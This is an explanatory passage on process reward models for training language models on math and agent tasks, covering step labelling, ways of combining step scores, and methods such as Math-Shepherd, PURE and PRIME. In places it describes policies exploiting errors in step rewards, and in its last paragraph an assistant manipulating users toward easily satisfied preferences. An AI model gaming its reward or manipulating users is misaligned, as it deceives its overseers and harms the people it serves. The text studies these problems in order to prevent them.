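A step is more likely to get a hard label of 1 when the completer makes more attempts from it. Suppose the completer succeeds from some step 10% of the time. The step gets a label of 1 with probability $1 - 0.9^4$ = 0.34 after four attempts and 0.57 after eight. Wang and colleagues saw this effect when they marked 160 steps by hand. Hard labels from four attempts by a large completer matched their marks 86% of the time, but the match got worse with more attempts, while soft labels kept improving. Verifiers trained on the two kinds of label performed about equally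 well, so they used hard labels, which were simpler to train on.

They then trained policies with PPO and compared a reward after every step with a single outcome reward at the end. The figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Policy and test | Before PPO | Outcome reward | Step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA 2 7B, MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral 7B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
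| Mistral 7B, MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

Step rewards did better every time, by 0.8 to 2.4 points. But like most tests of denser rewards, these comparisons changed the reward model as well as the timing of the rewards. The step-trained model was also better at picking one solution out of 256, a task that timing doesn't affect. With a 70-billion-parameter generator, it chose a correct answer for 44.5% of MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for the outcome model. Some of the advantage of step rewards in PPO may therefore come from more accurate scores.

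Wang and colleagues also report that training on their automatic labels produced a better verifier than training on the human labels in PRM800K. This is weak evidence against human labels, because the PRM800K labels were for solutions by GPT-4, the test used solutions by other models, and the automatic dataset was four times larger.

### What a step label means

An example in *Math-Shepherd* shows how a score for potential can differ from a score for correctness. The problem asks for the thirteenth term of an arithmetic sequence that starts at 18 and whose first six terms have the same sum as its first seven. The solution that the reward model favoured gives the sum of the first six terms as $108 + 30d$, where $d$ is the difference between neighbouring terms. The correct sum is $108 + 15d$, so the step is wrong as printed, but it scored 0.85. The error is harmless if the solver then adds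 the seventh term, $18 + 6d$, to get the second sum, because the two sums are equal only if that term is zero, which gives $d = -3$ with either expression. The score is therefore reasonable as the chance of still getting the right answer, though too high as a measure of the step's accuracy.

Suppose a solver starts with a 0.6 chance of success and takes three steps.

| Step | Correct? | Chance of success afterwards | Change |
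|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the problem | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Finds the key equation | 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Makes an arithmetic slip | 0 | 0.3 | −0.6 |

Correctness resembles a reward, since it concerns only what is in the step. The chance of success is a value, and the change in that chance is an advantage. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* that the PRM800K team used correctness, while Wang and colleagues used the chance of success. Yuan and colleagues prefer to use the change in that chance.

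Someone who marks a step may be judging the step itself, as with partial return, or what it makes possible, as with regret. DeepMind's 2022 instructions asked for both. They counted a step as a major mistake if it stated something false, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right solution, even if it was true.

Labelling rules also differ in how they treat steps after an error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses only the position of the first wrong step, because correctness may become ambiguous after that. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for checking solutions to hard problems, counts any step based on an earlier error as incorrect. *VersaPRM* (2025) says a step that corrects an earlier mistake can count as good, and it counts a logical step as good even if that step turns out to lead in the wrong direction.

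These rules matter for a model that checks its own work. Suppose it writes that four pens at £3 each cost £14, then corrects this to £12, then works out the change from £20. The 2022 rule labels all three steps incorrect because the first one is. Under the *VersaPRM* criteria, the correction can be labelled good. With sampled completions, the first step might get a soft label of 0.25 and the second a label close to 1. A policy trained on the first set of labels would not be rewarded for correcting itself, while training on either of the other two would encourage correction.

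#### Rewarding progress

If the value itself were the reward, the step in the table that restates the problem would earn 0.6, although it achieves nothing. *Rewarding Progress* (2024) argues for rewarding the advantage instead, along with the final outcome. Restating the problem then earns nothing, and finding the equation earns 0.3.

The intermediate values cancel in the total, as they did with R3HF's token rewards, so adding these rewards to the outcome reward doesn't change which policy is best. *Rewarding Progress* recommends them mainly for exploration, to help the policy find good steps sooner.

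The chance of success also depends on which policy continues the solution. *Rewarding Progress* recommends measuring progress with a separate *prover* policy instead of the one in training. In an invented example, a weak policy's chance might rise from 1% to 2% after it finds the key equation, which is a very small reward for an important step. An extremely strong prover could have a 99% chance both before and after. A prover of middling ability might go from 30% to 60%, which distinguishes the useful step from a useless one. The strongest available model therefore need not be the best prover.

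### Combining step scores

To choose among whole solutions, a program has to combine each solution's step scores into a single score. Suppose one solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, and another has 0.7, 0.7 and 0.6.

| Rule | First solution | Second solution | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 2.1 | 2.0 | First |
| Product | 0.24 | 0.29 | Second |
| Minimum | 0.3 | 0.6 | Second |
| Last step | 0.3 | 0.6 | Second |

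Summing the step scores, as the 2017 method did for clips, lets two good steps make up for a bad one. That is reasonable for a robot that stumbles and recovers. In a proof, one false line can invalidate everything after it, so Wang and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues both used the minimum score instead. As with Yang and colleagues' token rewards, a sum of scores between 0 and 1 also favours longer solutions, whereas adding steps can never raise a minimum.

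*Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) uses the product of the step scores. If each score is the probability that a step is correct given that the earlier ones were, the product is the probability that the whole solution is correct. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* builds its training objective from the same step probabilities. For the first solution, the chance that the first error is at step 3 is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.57, and the chance of no error is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.24, the product in the table. Long solutions tend to get low products. Five steps with scores of 0.98 have a product of 0.90, and twenty have a product of 0.67. This is fair if every step really has a 2% chance of being wrong, but much too harsh if the model just never outputs more than 0.98.

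The best rule for combining step scores therefore depends on the labels. If each score already covers all the steps so far, as in DeepMind's process model, the last score is enough, and multiplying the scores would count an early error several times. The last score also suits models whose scores are value estimates, because it is based on the most information.

The current version of *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes another danger of adding up scores during reinforcement learning: the errors in imperfect step rewards accumulate, which lets a policy gain reward from steps whose scores are too high. The survey also describes PURE, a method that replaces the sum with a minimum. Each step up to and including the worst one gets a return equal to the lowest score, and later steps get zero. If a solution's scores are 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, ordinary undiscounted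 returns from each step onwards are 2.1, 1.2 and 0.9. Under PURE they are 0.3, 0.3 and 0, so the policy can raise its reward only by improving its weakest step.

### Step rewards from final answers alone

Sampling eight completions from each of ten steps takes 80 completions per solution. Yuan and colleagues found that collecting labels this way took 38.8 times as much computation as training an outcome model. Their alternative needs only the marks for final answers. They define the score of a whole solution as $\beta$ times the log-ratio between a trained model $\pi$ and a reference model $\rho$, as in DPO, and train it to match those marks. The part of the score that has accumulated by step $t$ is

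$$q_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_{\le t} \mid x)}{\rho(y_{\le t} \mid x)} = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\rho}\big[e^{r(y)/\beta} \,\big|\, x, y_{\le t}\big],$$

where $r(y)$ is the score of the complete solution and the average is over the ways $\rho$ might finish it. The reward for a step is the change in $q$. Rafailov and colleagues had reached a similar result for DPO, but Yuan and colleagues show that it doesn't depend on the loss. Cross-entropy works too, so the method can learn from single solutions marked right or wrong, with no need for pairs.

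The formula's average lies between the plain mean and the maximum, which correspond to the soft and hard labels. Yuan and colleagues argue that it is more accurate than either because soft labels are too low and hard labels too high. But a value between the two can still be inaccurate. If three of eight completions have a score of 1 and the rest 0, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. The formula gives 0.50 when $\beta$ is 1 and 0.95 when $\beta$ is 0.05, the setting in the experiments. On this scale, that setting would give a value nearly as high as the hard label.

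The equation also holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, because it follows from probabilities summing to 1. It shows that $q_t$ summarises the scores the model would give to finished solutions. Only experiments can show whether those scores are accurate.

Yuan and colleagues trained their models on eight solutions to each of 33,000 problems, then used them to pick the best of 64 solutions to each test problem from MATH. The models outperformed the team's own reproduction of Math-Shepherd. Adding Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no further improvement, perhaps because those labels also come from final answers and so add little information. Training made only one of the models better at writing solutions, and that model was the worst at choosing them.

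PRIME, a method from 2025, applies the idea during reinforcement learning. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, it keeps updating the step-reward model on the correctness of the policy's latest answers, then trains the policy on the step rewards and outcome rewards together. Updating the reward model addresses a weakness Wang and colleagues noticed in their fixed one. After PPO improved the policy, choosing solutions by the reward model's scores solved 41.1% of MATH problems, while majority vote solved 42.3%.

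### Process rewards beside checked answers

When a problem has a known answer, a program can compare the policy's answer with it and assign a reward of 1 or 0 at the last token. This is a terminal reward like the one for summaries in 2020, but it comes from a check instead of a learned score, so the policy has no reward model to exploit.

PRIME and PURE both turn such rewards into advantages by comparing several solutions to the same problem. Suppose four solutions earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. Subtracting the average of the other three rewards from each gives the right solution an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −0.33. If there is no other reward, every token in a solution shares the same advantage, much as every step in a 2017 clip got the same push. If all four solutions are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing, even if one solution went wrong only in the last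 line.

Process rewards can distinguish between such solutions. *VeriGate* (2026) cites studies in which these rewards improved credit assignment and made learning more efficient. But it warns against using them as the main reward, because the models that supply them learn from imperfect labels, and a policy can exploit their errors without reasoning any better. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) reports a 2024 finding that existing process reward models usually failed on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Language models prompted to criticise solutions step by step did better.

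The early experiments give little evidence on whether process rewards work better than checking the final answer. *Math-Shepherd* compared its process rewards with a learned outcome model, although a program could have checked the training answers directly. DeepMind compared process rewards with checked answers in 2022. When each model wrote only one solution, final-answer error was 35.0% after training on checked answers, 34.4% with the process model and 31.2% with the outcome model. The process model was trained on few labels, so this is a poor test of what such models could do with more. Still, the small difference between the process model and checked answers gives no strong reason to replace a reliable check.

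Most of the methods above therefore keep the outcome reward and add step rewards to it, as PRIME, PURE and *Rewarding Progress* do. Another approach is to extend the answer check to smaller steps. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a process reward model brings back the opacity and exploitability that checking answers had removed. It proposes using a program to test whether each operation's result fits its declared type. This check needs no step labels, but it covers only what the declaration specifies. For example, it could confirm that an operation returned a date without showing that the date was correct.

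Human step labels are still in use. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains on a fifth of a deduplicated PRM800K and on solutions labeled only by their outcomes. Some tasks need more than one kind of check. When a model answers questions by searching documents, a step can follow logically from the previous one but have no support in the retrieved text, so *PRO-Step* (2026) trains a process reward model to assess both the logic and the evidence.

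#### Actions of an agent

Most steps in a calculation are clearly right or wrong, but an agent's action, such as opening a file or running a search, often isn't. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that the quality of such an action has to be estimated from how the task eventually turns out. Step labels for agents therefore tend to be values, which estimate the eventual outcome.

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Step Rewards* (2025) returns to training the reward model on comparisons. It notes that PRIME works only with binary outcomes, while a comparison requires only that one attempt at a task be better than another. It sums the rewards for the actions in each attempt and puts the two sums into the 2017 formula. As in DPO, each reward is $\beta$ times a log-ratio, in this case of the probabilities that the step-reward model and the agent's previous policy give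 the action. Both attempts start from the same point, unlike most pairs of clips in the 2017 work.

An agent's environment can also be partly random, unlike the setting in which a model writes a text response. The log-ratios of the best policy are then advantages, which measure how good each action was on average, but the comparison may reflect how one attempt happened to turn out. If an agent submits untested code that works by luck, training on the outcome would favour an action that usually fails. The regret model separates good decisions from good luck only if the labels also make that distinction.

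How engineers define the labels also affects an agent's incentives. Uesato and colleagues give the example of an assistant trained to maximise its users' overall satisfaction, which might steer people towards preferences that are easy to satisfy. If people instead judge each action by itself, later changes in their preferences don't affect that action's reward, so training doesn't favour causing those changes. This argument works for labels that judge whether an action is correct, but not for labels that estimate eventual satisfaction. Those would give the manipulative action a high score because it makes a high rating more likely.
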